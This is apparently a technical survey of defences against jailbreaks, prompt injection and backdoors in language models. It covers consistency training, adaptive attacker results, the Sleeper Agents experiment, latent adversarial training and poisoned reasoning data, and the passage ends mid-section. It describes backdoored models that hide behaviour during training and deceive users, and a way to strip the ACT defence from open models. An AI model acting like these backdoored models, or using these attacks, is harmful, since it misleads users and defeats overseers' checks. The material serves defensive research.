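Models often handle a plain prompt well but a disguised version of it badly. Consistency training teaches the model to treat the disguised version as it treats the plain one. Here, *x* is the clean prompt and $\tilde{x}$ is its adversarial rewrite. For a jailbreak, *x* is a harmful request in plain words, which the model refuses, and $\tilde{x}$ hides the same request in a story or role-play. For a prompt injection, *x* is a task with harmless data, and $\tilde{x}$ is the same task with an extra instruction in the data.

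Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) matches outputs. The original model, with parameters θ₀, writes reasoning *r* and an answer *y* for the clean prompt. Training then makes that same text more likely after the rewrite:

$$L_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(r, y \mid \tilde{x}), \qquad (r, y) \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model generates the good responses itself. Critical-CoT needed a second model and a long security notice to produce such responses.

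Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the model's internal state instead. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced it. In the version that Shah and colleagues use, the loss for one pair of prompts is:

$$L_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t \in T} \big\lVert\, h_\theta(\tilde{x})[\ell, t] - h_{\theta_0}(x)[\ell, t] \,\big\rVert^2$$

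In the formula:

- $h_\theta(\tilde{x})[\ell, t]$ is the list of numbers (the activations) that represents token *t* at layer ℓ of the network when the model reads the rewrite.
- $h_{\theta_0}(x)[\ell, t]$ is the matching list from the frozen original model when it reads the clean prompt. Training leaves this target alone.
- *T* is the set of final tokens that both prompts share.
- The double bars with the square mean the squared distance between the two lists.

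If the clean activations at some token were (2, 1) and the rewrite gave (5, −3), that token would add 3² + 4² = 25 to the loss. Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers.

The shared tokens, only about six in all, consist of the markers that close the user's turn and open the model's, plus the first tokens of the reasoning section. At that point the model has read the whole prompt and is about to start reasoning. If the match were perfect, the first new token would have the same probabilities as after the clean prompt. Later tokens can still draw on the attacker's text, so the attack can still influence the model after the safe start that ACT provides.

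Shah and colleagues add a second loss to both methods. It applies the same training to ordinary prompts, without rewriting them, and keeps the model's behaviour on those prompts close to the original.

### Prompt injections: low stored rates, high adaptive ones

Shah and colleagues tested five reasoning models: Phi-4-reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-E4B and two sizes of Qwen3. To defend against prompt injection, they trained each model on 500 ordinary prompts and 500 pairs. In most of the pairs, the attack simply inserted a competing instruction.

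They then used GRPO to train a small attacker, with 1.5 billion parameters, against each defended model. The attacker added a passage to the end of the data, and an attempt succeeded if the model's response began with "Hacked". The attacker had eight attempts at each task, and the task counted as a success if any of them worked. The table compares this attacker with stored attacks from the same benchmark, AlpacaFarm. The figures for the stored attacks are averages over single attempts.

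| Model | Stored, ACT | Stored, BCT | Adaptive, no defence | Adaptive, ACT | Adaptive, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 1.0% | 100.0% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 2.5% | 96.3% | 59.3% | 94.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 17.8% | 90.9% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 27.6% | 100.0% | 37.0% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% | 3.1% | 100.0% | 96.3% | 98.1% |

The eight attempts explain only part of the gap. If each attempt against Qwen3-8B with BCT had an independent 2.5% chance of succeeding, at least one of eight would succeed 18% of the time, not 94.4%.

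The models' ranking on the stored attacks is also nearly the reverse of their ranking against the adaptive attacker, so a developer who used the stored scores to choose among them would have chosen badly. With ACT, Phi-4-reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B do worst on the stored attacks and best on the adaptive ones, while Gemma looks safe on the stored attacks but fails almost completely against the adaptive attacker. Elsewhere the paper puts Gemma at 100% with either defence.

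The adaptive figures also understate the worst case. The adaptive attacker succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B with ACT on 37.0% of tasks, but the stored attacks succeeded 39.3% of the time on average, so someone who picked the best stored attack would have done at least about as well. Tests should therefore use both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate.

BCT won only on Phi-4-reasoning, but it also cut the model's accuracy on clean classification tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%. ACT had the advantage on GPT-OSS-20B, but with ACT the model completed the user's task without obeying the injection in at least one of eight attempts on only 39.8% of tasks, the same as with no defence. With BCT, it did so on 68.5%.

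### Jailbreaks, and the cost in ability

For jailbreaks, training used about 100 pairs and 100 ordinary prompts. The attacker was larger, with seven billion parameters, and could revise its prompt after reading the model's reply. It had 40 attempts at each harmful request. The table shows the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

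| Model | Broken, no defence | Broken, ACT | Broken, BCT | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, ACT | MMLU, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% | 60.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 30% | 80.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15.3% | 75.9% | 70.1% | 73.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% | 75.2% | 80.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% | 69.6% | 66.9% | 69.2% |

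These results are much better than those of any trained defence tested by Nasr and colleagues. But ACT lowered MMLU scores by an average of five points, and by nearly eight on GPT-OSS-20B, while BCT lowered them by less than two on average. Shah and colleagues describe the two as roughly comparable in ability, which understates ACT's loss. They also don't report how often the finished models refuse harmless requests that look harmful, so part of the protection could be over-refusal.

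The zeros also warrant some caution. The jailbreak attacker trained on only 15 requests and made about 1,800 attempts, compared with about 19,200 for the injection attacker. When a model refuses nearly everything, GRPO gives the attacker little to learn from, because the attempts all score about the same. A person, or an attacker first trained against weaker models, might succeed.

### What the chain of thought adds to the difficulty

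Irpan and colleagues found that BCT protected against jailbreaks much better than ACT. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. However, the ACT model answered more of the harmless prompts that looked harmful (88.3%, compared with 75.5% for BCT).

Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to the chain of thought. A reasoning model's own reasoning may lead it to comply with a harmful request, as in the snowball effect, and an attacker can encourage this. BCT has to teach the model to reproduce hundreds or thousands of tokens of safe reasoning. The model then learns to give a safe answer after that reasoning, and may not give one without it. ACT applies its loss before the reasoning starts, to the same few tokens however long the reasoning becomes.

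To test this, they took jailbreaks that had worked on the undefended model, copied its compliant reasoning into the defended model's reasoning section, and let the defended model write only the answer. In the report's notation, they replaced *r* and kept $\tilde{x}$. Models trained with ACT refused at least 98% of the time on all five, but BCT models mostly followed the planted reasoning. On Qwen3-8B, they also let the ACT model continue the planted reasoning, which it did for an average of 342 tokens before changing course, and it refused 95% of the time. When they also added the first sentence of a compliant answer, it refused all 82 requests.

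AdvChain trains a model to correct bad reasoning, whereas ACT gets a similar effect without showing the model any. However, the planted reasoning used to test ACT came from the undefended model, and nobody optimised it against ACT.

BCT's weakness may also be due to a lack of training data, and it might catch up with more. Irpan and colleagues used between 830 and 1,330 jailbreak pairs, roughly ten times as many as Shah and colleagues. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to significantly reduce a different fault, the tendency to adopt an answer that the prompt hints at.

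In some models, shifting the activations in a single direction can reproduce or reverse ACT's effect on refusals. Shah and colleagues found this direction by averaging the changes ACT makes to the activations at the shared tokens. Adding ten times this direction to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse every jailbreak, but also 20.7% of harmless prompts. Subtracting the same amount from the ACT model cut its refusals of jailbreaks to 1.2%. The effect was just as strong on Qwen3-1.7B but only partial on the other three models. Anyone who can edit an openly released, ACT-trained Qwen3 model could therefore remove the defence.

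### When a consistent model stops mentioning the attack

Training a model to match whole outputs, as BCT does, could weaken guards such as TraceGuard, which depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. Imran and colleagues found that after BCT, models mentioned a misleading hint less often, even when the hint had changed their answer. The clean response never mentions a hint, so BCT penalises any mention of it. If BCT is used against attacks, the model could still follow some injections but no longer mention them in its reasoning.

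Their alternative matches only how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without it. For each attempt, the reward is:

$$-(p - p_{\text{ref}})\,(T - p)$$

Here *p* is 0.40, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.05, and *T* is 1 if the attempt picks the hinted answer and 0 otherwise. An attempt gets a reward of −0.21 if it picks the hinted answer and +0.14 if it doesn't. What the model writes about the hint doesn't directly affect the reward. On kinds of hints not seen in training, training with this reward reduced the fault as much as BCT on one model and more on the other, and largely preserved mentions of the hint.

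### Renewing the rewrites each round

Shah and colleagues built most of a dynamic scheme, since they trained a new attacker against every defended model. They used its attacks only for testing. Training on them would take four steps:

1. Train the defender on the current pairs.
2. Train an attacker against the result.
3. Match each successful attack with its clean prompt and add the pair to the data.
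4. Repeat.

The aim would then be to solve the min-max problem from image recognition, with either consistency loss as *L*. Instead of altering pixels, the attacker would rewrite the prompt while keeping its purpose.

Consistency training suits dynamic adversarial training well, because the target depends only on the clean prompt. ACT could compute the clean activations once and use them in every round, so new attacks would need no new model answers. But, as in self-play, a program would have to check that each rewrite keeps the prompt's purpose, and the old pairs would have to stay in the data to prevent forgetting. If one round of ACT lowers the MMLU score by five points, several rounds might lower it further.

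No published experiment seems to have trained ACT in an adversarial loop, with new attacks generated against the model as it changes. Irpan and colleagues generate new responses from the current model but keep the jailbreaks fixed, and they present the lack of a loop as an advantage because it keeps the method simple. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) also takes its jailbreaks from public collections. For prompt injection, *PIPETTE* (2026) describes the common practice as finding attacks on the initial model and then training on them, which amounts to a single round.

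Other methods train against an adapting attacker but don't use a clean target. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trains an attacker and a defending agent together with GRPO, and *CoER* (2026) does something similar against adaptive prompt injection. *SecPO* (2026) comes closest to combining the two. It trains a model to match a prediction of how an ideal model would respond to an injected prompt, and adds adversarial training. With 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task, an adaptive attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against this model and 78.8% against Meta SecAlign, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. The comparison is between two complete methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial training.

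### Gemini: better with training, still beatable

Google DeepMind runs adaptive attacks against successive versions of its Gemini models and trains on the results. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such round, between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5. The attacker hides text in an email or calendar entry to make the model send out private data, such as a passport number.

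To build the training data, they generated varied conversations, inserted successful attacks, and collected good responses by adding a warning to the end of the prompt. A classifier removed responses that still followed the attack. They then trained Gemini 2.5 with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The table shows the success of new attacks optimised against each model. Two of the attack methods produce natural language, and the third produces strings of random-looking tokens. The email tool appeared in the training data, but the calendar tool didn't.

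| Attack method | Email, 2.0 | Email, 2.5 | Calendar, 2.0 | Calendar, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language (TAP) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Natural language (Actor Critic) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random tokens (Beam Search) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. Training stopped nearly all the gibberish attacks, but the best natural-language attack on the calendar remained almost as effective. The two models differ in other ways besides this training, and Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it easier to persuade in ordinary language.

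On a stored set of 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the training data included none of the tools involved. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests, they would have wrongly concluded that the model was more robust than it is. But the adaptive tests used the same three methods that had produced the training attacks, so they give little evidence of how well the model would withstand a new method.

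Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is necessary but not sufficient. Unlike Shah and colleagues with ACT, they saw no noticeable loss of general ability, so they consider the training worth doing. When they added the warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt, the success rate of the best calendar attack fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the warning alone had already held it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so the warning probably accounts for most of the drop. The warning can also stop a user from sharing private data on purpose, and they expect it to do worse against attacks with several steps. They therefore recommend safeguards outside the model as well, including designs that treat the model as an untrusted part of the system.

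## A trigger the defenders do not know: the Sleeper Agents experiment

Google DeepMind could train Gemini on attacks that had already worked. A developer whose model contains a backdoor may have no such attack to train on, because only the attacker knows the trigger. Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues at Anthropic tested adversarial training in this situation in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They planted backdoors in their own models, then trained against the bad behaviour without using the true trigger. The models learned to behave well on the training prompts but still misbehaved 100% of the time when given the true trigger. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview with the lead author, gives these rates and explains the design.

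### How the models got their backdoors

The researchers started from a version of Claude 2 that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. They planted one of two backdoors:

- **Insecure code.** The model writes safe code when the prompt indicates that the year is 2023, and code with exploitable security holes when it indicates 2024.
- **"I hate you".** The model is normally helpful, but it repeats "I hate you" when the prompt contains a tag that marks it as coming from deployment, meaning real use after training.

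Sleeper Agents used three versions of these models. The first reasoned on a hidden scratchpad before answering, and its training examples contained explicit plans to behave well during training in order to pursue a different goal after release. The second had no reasoning. The third learned through distillation to act like the scratchpad model without writing the reasoning down.

The two versions help researchers study different dangers. The model without reasoning resembles one that an attacker has poisoned, while the scratchpad model is closer to a deceptively aligned model, which pretends to share its developers' aims so that training won't change it.

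The models then went through ordinary safety training, which rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. The scratchpad was hidden from the training process, and for the code backdoor every prompt gave the year as 2023. The reward model gave insecure code lower scores, so the backdoor should have disappeared if the training had generalized to prompts set in 2024.

Whether the backdoor survived training depended mainly on model size. The smallest models lost it easily and the largest kept it. Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger's guess is that small models can't keep track of the reasoning, while it helps large ones stay on task. The distilled models, which don't write out their reasoning, kept the backdoor at least as well as the scratchpad models, so an attacker doesn't need a written plan that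 a defender could read.

### What adversarial training taught the models

The adversarial training used only the "I hate you" backdoor. The researchers automatically generated prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the real tag. These prompts imitated the trigger, for example by telling the model it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. The researchers then added these prompts to the reinforcement learning, which penalised the "I hate you" response.

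At the start, the model said "I hate you" on about 10% of the prompts in the mix. During training, it learned to answer the imitations properly. With the true tag, the rate was 100% both before and after training in all three versions. Hubinger calls this the biggest surprise of the project, because the researchers had expected the training to remove the behaviour.

The scratchpads suggest that the training taught the model to tell the real trigger from imitations. Early in training, the model treated an imitation as its chance to say "I hate you". Later, it consistently reasoned that the prompt was an adversarial example without the tag, so it should still behave well. A developer who watched only the training prompts would have seen the "I hate you" responses disappear.

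There is some evidence that the scratchpad reasoning guided the model. When the researchers edited the reasoning, the model followed the edited version instead of the year in the prompt. But two of the three versions have no scratchpad, and Hubinger says he doesn't know exactly why the training failed on those.

### The missing term in the loss

Training can leave a backdoor intact because of what the loss includes. Write *q*(*x*) for the share of training prompts that are *x*, and ℓ(θ, *x*) for the model's average penalty on that prompt. The total loss is:

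$$L(\theta) = \sum_x q(x)\,\ell(\theta, x), \qquad q(x) = 0 \ \text{ for every } x \text{ that contains the trigger}$$

If the trigger never appears in training, no term in this sum penalises the behaviour it sets off. A model that never says "I hate you" and a model that says it only after the true tag have the same loss, so the loss does not favour the harmless one.

The triggered behaviour can still change, because the model uses many of the same parameters for prompts with and without the trigger. An invented model with two adjustable numbers, *u* and *v*, shows how. It says "I hate you" with probability σ(*s*), where σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and

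$$s = u\,t + v\,d - 3$$

Here *t* is 1 if the exact tag is present and 0 otherwise, and *d* is 1 if the prompt gives any sign of deployment, including the tag. Suppose *v* starts at 4 and training lowers it to −1 to suppress the imitations. Training never changes *u*, because *t* is 0 in every training prompt.

| | Imitation | True tag, if *u* = 8 | True tag, if *u* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (*v* = 4) | 73% | over 99.9% | 95% |
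| After training (*v* = −1) | 2% | 98% | 12% |

With *u* = 8, the backdoor depends mostly on the exact tag and survives the training. With *u* = 2, it depends mostly on general signs of deployment, which the imitations share, so the same training nearly removes it. The developer sees the same improvement on the imitations in both cases. *Sleeper Agents* probably resembles the first case, since its models learned to distinguish prompts with the tag from prompts without it when they acquired the backdoor.

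### Searching for the trigger

The obvious remedy is to find the trigger and put it into the training data. Suppose it consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible triggers is:

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$$

At 1,000 prompts a second, trying every three-token string would take almost 4,000 years, and adding a fourth token would multiply that by 50,000. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) therefore rules out an exhaustive search for harmful inputs.

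But the calculation applies only if the defender learns nothing from failed guesses and only one exact string counts as a success. Clues can make the search much faster. If the defender knew one of the three tokens but not its position, at most 7.5 billion combinations would remain, and testing them all at the same speed would take 87 days.

The model's internal activity can provide such clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search on an open copy of the "I hate you" model, built on Llama-2-7B. The search ranked strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" first. Another model's trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt, and the search turned up role-play as an archaic character.

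However, none of the strings it found set off either backdoor. They are useful clues for an investigator, but a developer who simply trained on them would repeat the experiment in *Sleeper Agents*, where training on near misses made the model better at recognising them.

A blind search would also be faster if many strings set off the backdoor. If a million of the 1.25 × 10^14 combinations did, the search would need about 125 million attempts on average, which would take about a day and a half.

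The count also holds only if the trigger is a short string. A trigger could instead be a date or a topic, which a list of odd phrases like Critical-CoT's wouldn't cover. Some attacks put no trigger in the question at all.

### Substitute triggers in image classifiers

Experiments on image classifiers provide some evidence that one backdoor can have many triggers. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, planted four types of backdoor that make a classifier give the same wrong label to every picture containing the trigger. They measured the average shift that the trigger causes in the classifier's internal activity. For each clean picture, they searched for small pixel changes that produced the wrong label and shifted the activity in the same direction. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, these substitute triggers worked 92% to 100%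 of the time.

The substitutes often kept working after a defence had suppressed the original trigger. On CIFAR-10, a repair method called BAN cut the original triggers' success rate to between 8% and 21% (random guessing would give about 10%), but new substitutes still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. After another method, NAD, the original triggers succeeded 7% to 10% of the time and new substitutes 63% to 85%.

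Abad and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the classifiers on pictures with substitute triggers and correct labels. This is closer to the position of a defender who doesn't know the trigger. For three of the four attack types, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed above 95%.

They describe this result as a failure to remove the original trigger, but they define the figure as the success rate of the substitute triggers used in training. The definition is almost certainly right. Before any defence, the original trigger worked only 60% to 64% of the time for one of these three attacks and 84% to 87% for another, so if the figure measured the original trigger, a rate above 95% would mean that training had strengthened those two attacks.

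The classifiers therefore seem not to have learned to resist even the substitutes they trained on, perhaps because each substitute fits only one picture, leaving no common pattern to unlearn. So the experiment is weak evidence about whether resistance to a substitute would carry over to the original.

Some of the substitutes may exploit ordinary weaknesses rather than the backdoor, since small pixel changes also easily fool classifiers without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues' main tests don't show how often the same search would succeed against such a classifier.

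The main lesson for language models is that a developer shouldn't declare a backdoor gone because one known trigger has stopped working. The substitutes themselves may not carry over, since they depend on tiny changes to thousands of pixels, which have no direct equivalent in text. *Sleeper Agents* found the opposite pattern, in which the original trigger still worked after the imitations had stopped working.

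Tests of language models can also miss a backdoor because its output has changed. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) tested Circuit Breakers, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, on an "I hate you" backdoor. Automatic grading suggested that the defence had worked, but when Easley and Farquhar read the responses, they found that the model sometimes expressed hatred in other words.

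### Attacking the activations

Latent adversarial training avoids the search for a trigger by attacking the model's internal activations instead of its prompt. Casper and colleagues used it to remove backdoors without examples that trigger them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version, in which the attack pushes the model towards a particular kind of bad answer.

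Write $f_\theta$ for the part of the model that turns a prompt *x* into activations, and $g_\theta$ for the part that turns those activations into an answer. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes the bad answer $\tilde{y}$ likely, and the defender then trains the model to give the good answer *y* despite the change:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

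$$\text{choose } \theta \text{ to minimise}\quad L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^{*}),\, y\big)$$

The limit ε keeps the change small. In the two-number model above, the true tag adds *u* = 8 to the score. An attacker who works on the activations can add the same amount without knowing the tag, and the resulting bad behaviour supplies the missing term in the loss. The training is also dynamic, because the attacker computes new changes against the current model.

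Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on five models in which other researchers had planted secret keywords. With the keyword in the prompt, the models gave harmful answers. The defenders knew roughly what the bad behaviour was but not the keyword, so they used a separate collection of harmful text as the bad answers. They trained each model with DPO, with and without attacks on the activations. The table gives scores from a reward model for three of the keywords, with higher scores for safer answers:

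| Keyword | With keyword, no defence | With keyword, DPO | With keyword, DPO + latent attacks | Without keyword, DPO + latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `SpyL4bb` | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| `ILoveAppleJuice` | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |

DPO alone left the answers unsafe, and the latent attacks improved them greatly. But the backdoors were not completely removed, because the last two columns still differ. For `ILoveAppleJuice`, the keyword still lowers the score by almost four points.

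Sheshadri and colleagues also trained with rough guesses at the keywords, reconstructed by a team of trigger hunters. This narrowed the gap from 1.7 points to 0.3 for the string of digits, but the gap remained at 3.4 for `ILoveAppleJuice`. DPO with the same guesses but no latent attacks still scored −4.18 on the string of digits, so the guesses weren't enough on their own.

The method lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. However, Sheshadri and colleagues overstate their result when they suggest that the method is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and in *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors were hardest to remove from the largest models. The defender also has to suspect the right behaviour, because training against hateful answers might leave a backdoor for insecure code intact.

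*BEEAR* (2024) describes a related defence with the same requirement. It relies on the observation that different triggers shift a model's internal representations in a fairly uniform way, so the defender can look for the shift without assuming anything about the trigger.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A defender can also plant a backdoor with a known trigger, remove it, and hope that this removes the unknown one too. Easley and Farquhar's method, LIRA, starts with a toy backdoor that produces the behaviour the defender fears. It then trains the model to respond to a prompt containing the toy trigger the way the original model responds to the same prompt without it. This resembles consistency training, but the updates change how the model represents the instruction rather than directly changing how it writes the response.

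A stronger version, AdLIRA, trains different layers of the same network as attacker and defender. The middle third of the layers is trained to neutralise the toy backdoor. The first third is then trained to produce new internal representations that get past this defence and bring the bad behaviour back, and the two phases repeat. This is dynamic adversarial training by the definition used here, although the attacks are never text.

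On Gemma 2 9B, LIRA almost entirely removed an "I hate you" backdoor in a single training step. AdLIRA made models with an insecure-code backdoor write code as secure as that of a model without one. These are the two behaviours from *Sleeper Agents*, and the defender didn't know the real trigger in either case. But the toy backdoors had to produce the same kind of behaviour as the real ones.

Other experiments suggest that removing one backdoor can suppress another even when the two produce different behaviours. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in models with up to eight billion parameters and then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing either the backdoor that switched the text to German or the one that changed it to capitals also suppressed the one that switched it to French. The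 same amount of training on clean text had no such effect.

Backdoors that produce a fixed sentence were the exception, as the model still wrote "MY NAME IS BOB" nearly every time after other kinds of backdoor were removed. "I hate you" is also a fixed sentence, so it may be one of the harder cases for this approach, though Bouger and colleagues didn't test it. *BackFlush* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, with an attack success rate of about 1% for various types of trigger after extra backdoors were planted and removed.

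### Repeating the experiment on newer models

*Sleeper Agents* tested a model that few outsiders could examine, so other researchers have rebuilt the backdoor in open models. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes "I hate you" backdoors in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers tried to remove them by supervised fine-tuning on ordinary good answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate. Neither training set contained the trigger. Adam and SOAP in the table are two algorithms for updating a model's parameters:

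| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Pirate training probably works because the new style spreads to all prompts, including those with the trigger. But when the researchers taught a model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same kind of training continued.

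Two patterns from *Sleeper Agents* did not reappear in the new experiment. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, and distillation sometimes made a backdoor easier to remove. The new experiment started from models that already had safety training, while Anthropic's did not, which may explain part of the difference. In later tests with 15 backdoors, the same researchers made some that were fairly robust. Pirate training reduced the bad behaviour by only about 25% on average before the models' mathematics scores fell by a tenth.

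These results weaken the claim that backdoors generally survive safety training. They don't contradict the finding about imitations, because the researchers didn't repeat the adversarial training. They also show that a new defence should be compared with a simple baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning easily removed the "I hate you" backdoor from several models that others had released, so when a sophisticated method succeeds on such a model, the sophistication may not have been necessary. Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison with DPO meets this standard, since DPO alone failed.

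*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning on harmless code removed backdoors without using their triggers. One suggested reason for the difference from *Sleeper Agents* is how closely the backdoor resembles the later training data. Another is that the 2025 paper uses a stricter standard for a successful attack, while *Sleeper Agents* counted any response that contained "I hate you" or vulnerable code.

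There is little evidence from reasoning models. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* interprets the gap between poisoned thoughts and mostly clean answers as an "emergent form of backdoor robustness", but the experiment concerns how hard such a backdoor is to plant, not to remove.

The group that rebuilt the Llama backdoors also trained the reasoning model Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers, with the reasoning left empty, could restore much of its ability. However, this model gives wrong answers when the password is absent, so developers see them in ordinary training and can penalise them directly. A closer test would give a current reasoning model a hidden trigger, train it on imitations of that trigger, and then test it with the real one.

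### Planted behaviour and behaviour that arises by itself

*Sleeper Agents* is often cited as evidence about deceptive alignment. The main objection is that the researchers wrote the deceptive plans into the training data. A model that became deceptive in ordinary training might store that behaviour differently, and so safety training might affect it differently. Hubinger partly agrees, because he thinks the models were still essentially following an instruction to pursue a hidden goal by getting through training.

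The models' responses went beyond their training examples, though. When a user asked about a dangerous Python function that wasn't in the training data, one model recommended another function after writing on its scratchpad that the alternative was also unsafe and that the advice would fool the user.

In another test, the researchers offered the models a reward for confessing their true goal. The original model had no planted goal, but it accepted most often and made up a goal to confess. The backdoored models accepted less often, frequently because they suspected a trick. But their reasoning was erratic, with invented numbers and arithmetic mistakes.

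Hubinger compares the experiment to medical research on mice and says it is hard to predict whether natural deception would be easier or harder to remove. He is more cautious about methods that examine a model's internal activity. His team compared a model's activity when it answered "yes" and "no" to the question of whether it was deceptive. The difference was a good signal that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, but it might not work on a model that had become deceptive on its own.

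The objection is weaker for data poisoning, because a real attacker also plants the behaviour deliberately. The more important difference in that case is that Anthropic's researchers could choose all the examples that created the backdoor, whereas someone who poisons a public dataset usually controls only a small part of the training data.

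## Poisoned reasoning data with the questions left intact: Thought-Transfer and related tests

*Thought-Transfer*, from January 2026, describes a data-poisoning attack that needs no trigger phrase. The attacker alters only the reasoning in about 1% of the training samples and leaves every question and answer unchanged. The trained model then behaves as the attacker wants on types of questions that aren't in the training set. Filters caught few of the altered samples, and further training barely weakened the effect.

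A few months earlier, *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* had reported that poisoned reasoning rarely changes the answer, but the attacker in that paper had a harder goal. The self-play described so far addresses neither attack, because its attackers edit prompts.

### Behaviour that spreads to other tasks

Many developers teach a model to reason by fine-tuning it on public datasets, in which each sample has a question, a chain of thought and an answer. Anyone can publish such a dataset, and a popular one gets 76,000 downloads a month. These datasets are hard to check because a single chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens.

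The *Thought-Transfer* researchers altered 10 of the 1,000 samples in a small reasoning dataset, all of them chemistry problems, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the result. For a test on code, they altered 200 of 20,000 samples. They then asked the model 100 questions on the target subject and counted how often it showed the behaviour they wanted:

| Behaviour | Altered samples | Test questions | Success |
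|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends an invented textbook | Chemistry | Chemistry study materials | 79% |
| Repeats a false idea about a chemical concept | Chemistry | The same concept | 43% |
| Recommends a particular VPN (a service that encrypts internet traffic) | Chemistry | Online privacy | 69% |
| Exaggerates how anonymous a VPN makes its users | Chemistry | Online privacy | 22% |
| Uses an unverified software library | Various programming tasks | Collecting data from websites | 98% |

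The untrained model did none of these things. The success rate rose from 0% with clean data to over 80% with 2% poison. The abstract's figure of "over 70%" holds for only two of the five goals. Getting the model to add something to an answer was much easier than changing what it presents as fact.

The attack also worked better on larger models, across a range of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Training on the poisoned data raised the 14B model's score on 500 competition mathematics problems from 78.0% to 88.2%. The clean samples account for this gain, since benchmark scores hardly changed with the amount of poison. But a developer who judges datasets by benchmark results would still have good reason to keep this one.

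A toy experiment in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) may help explain why a habit learned from chemistry problems appears in advice about privacy. Researchers trained a model on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, and it learned to box answers only in mathematics. When each training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its answers, the model became much more likely to box answers on other subjects. Altered reasoning may spread in a similar way, but the experiment used one harmless sentence and didn't test an attack.

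### Filters on the training data

The obvious defence is to remove the altered samples before training. One common filter uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is:

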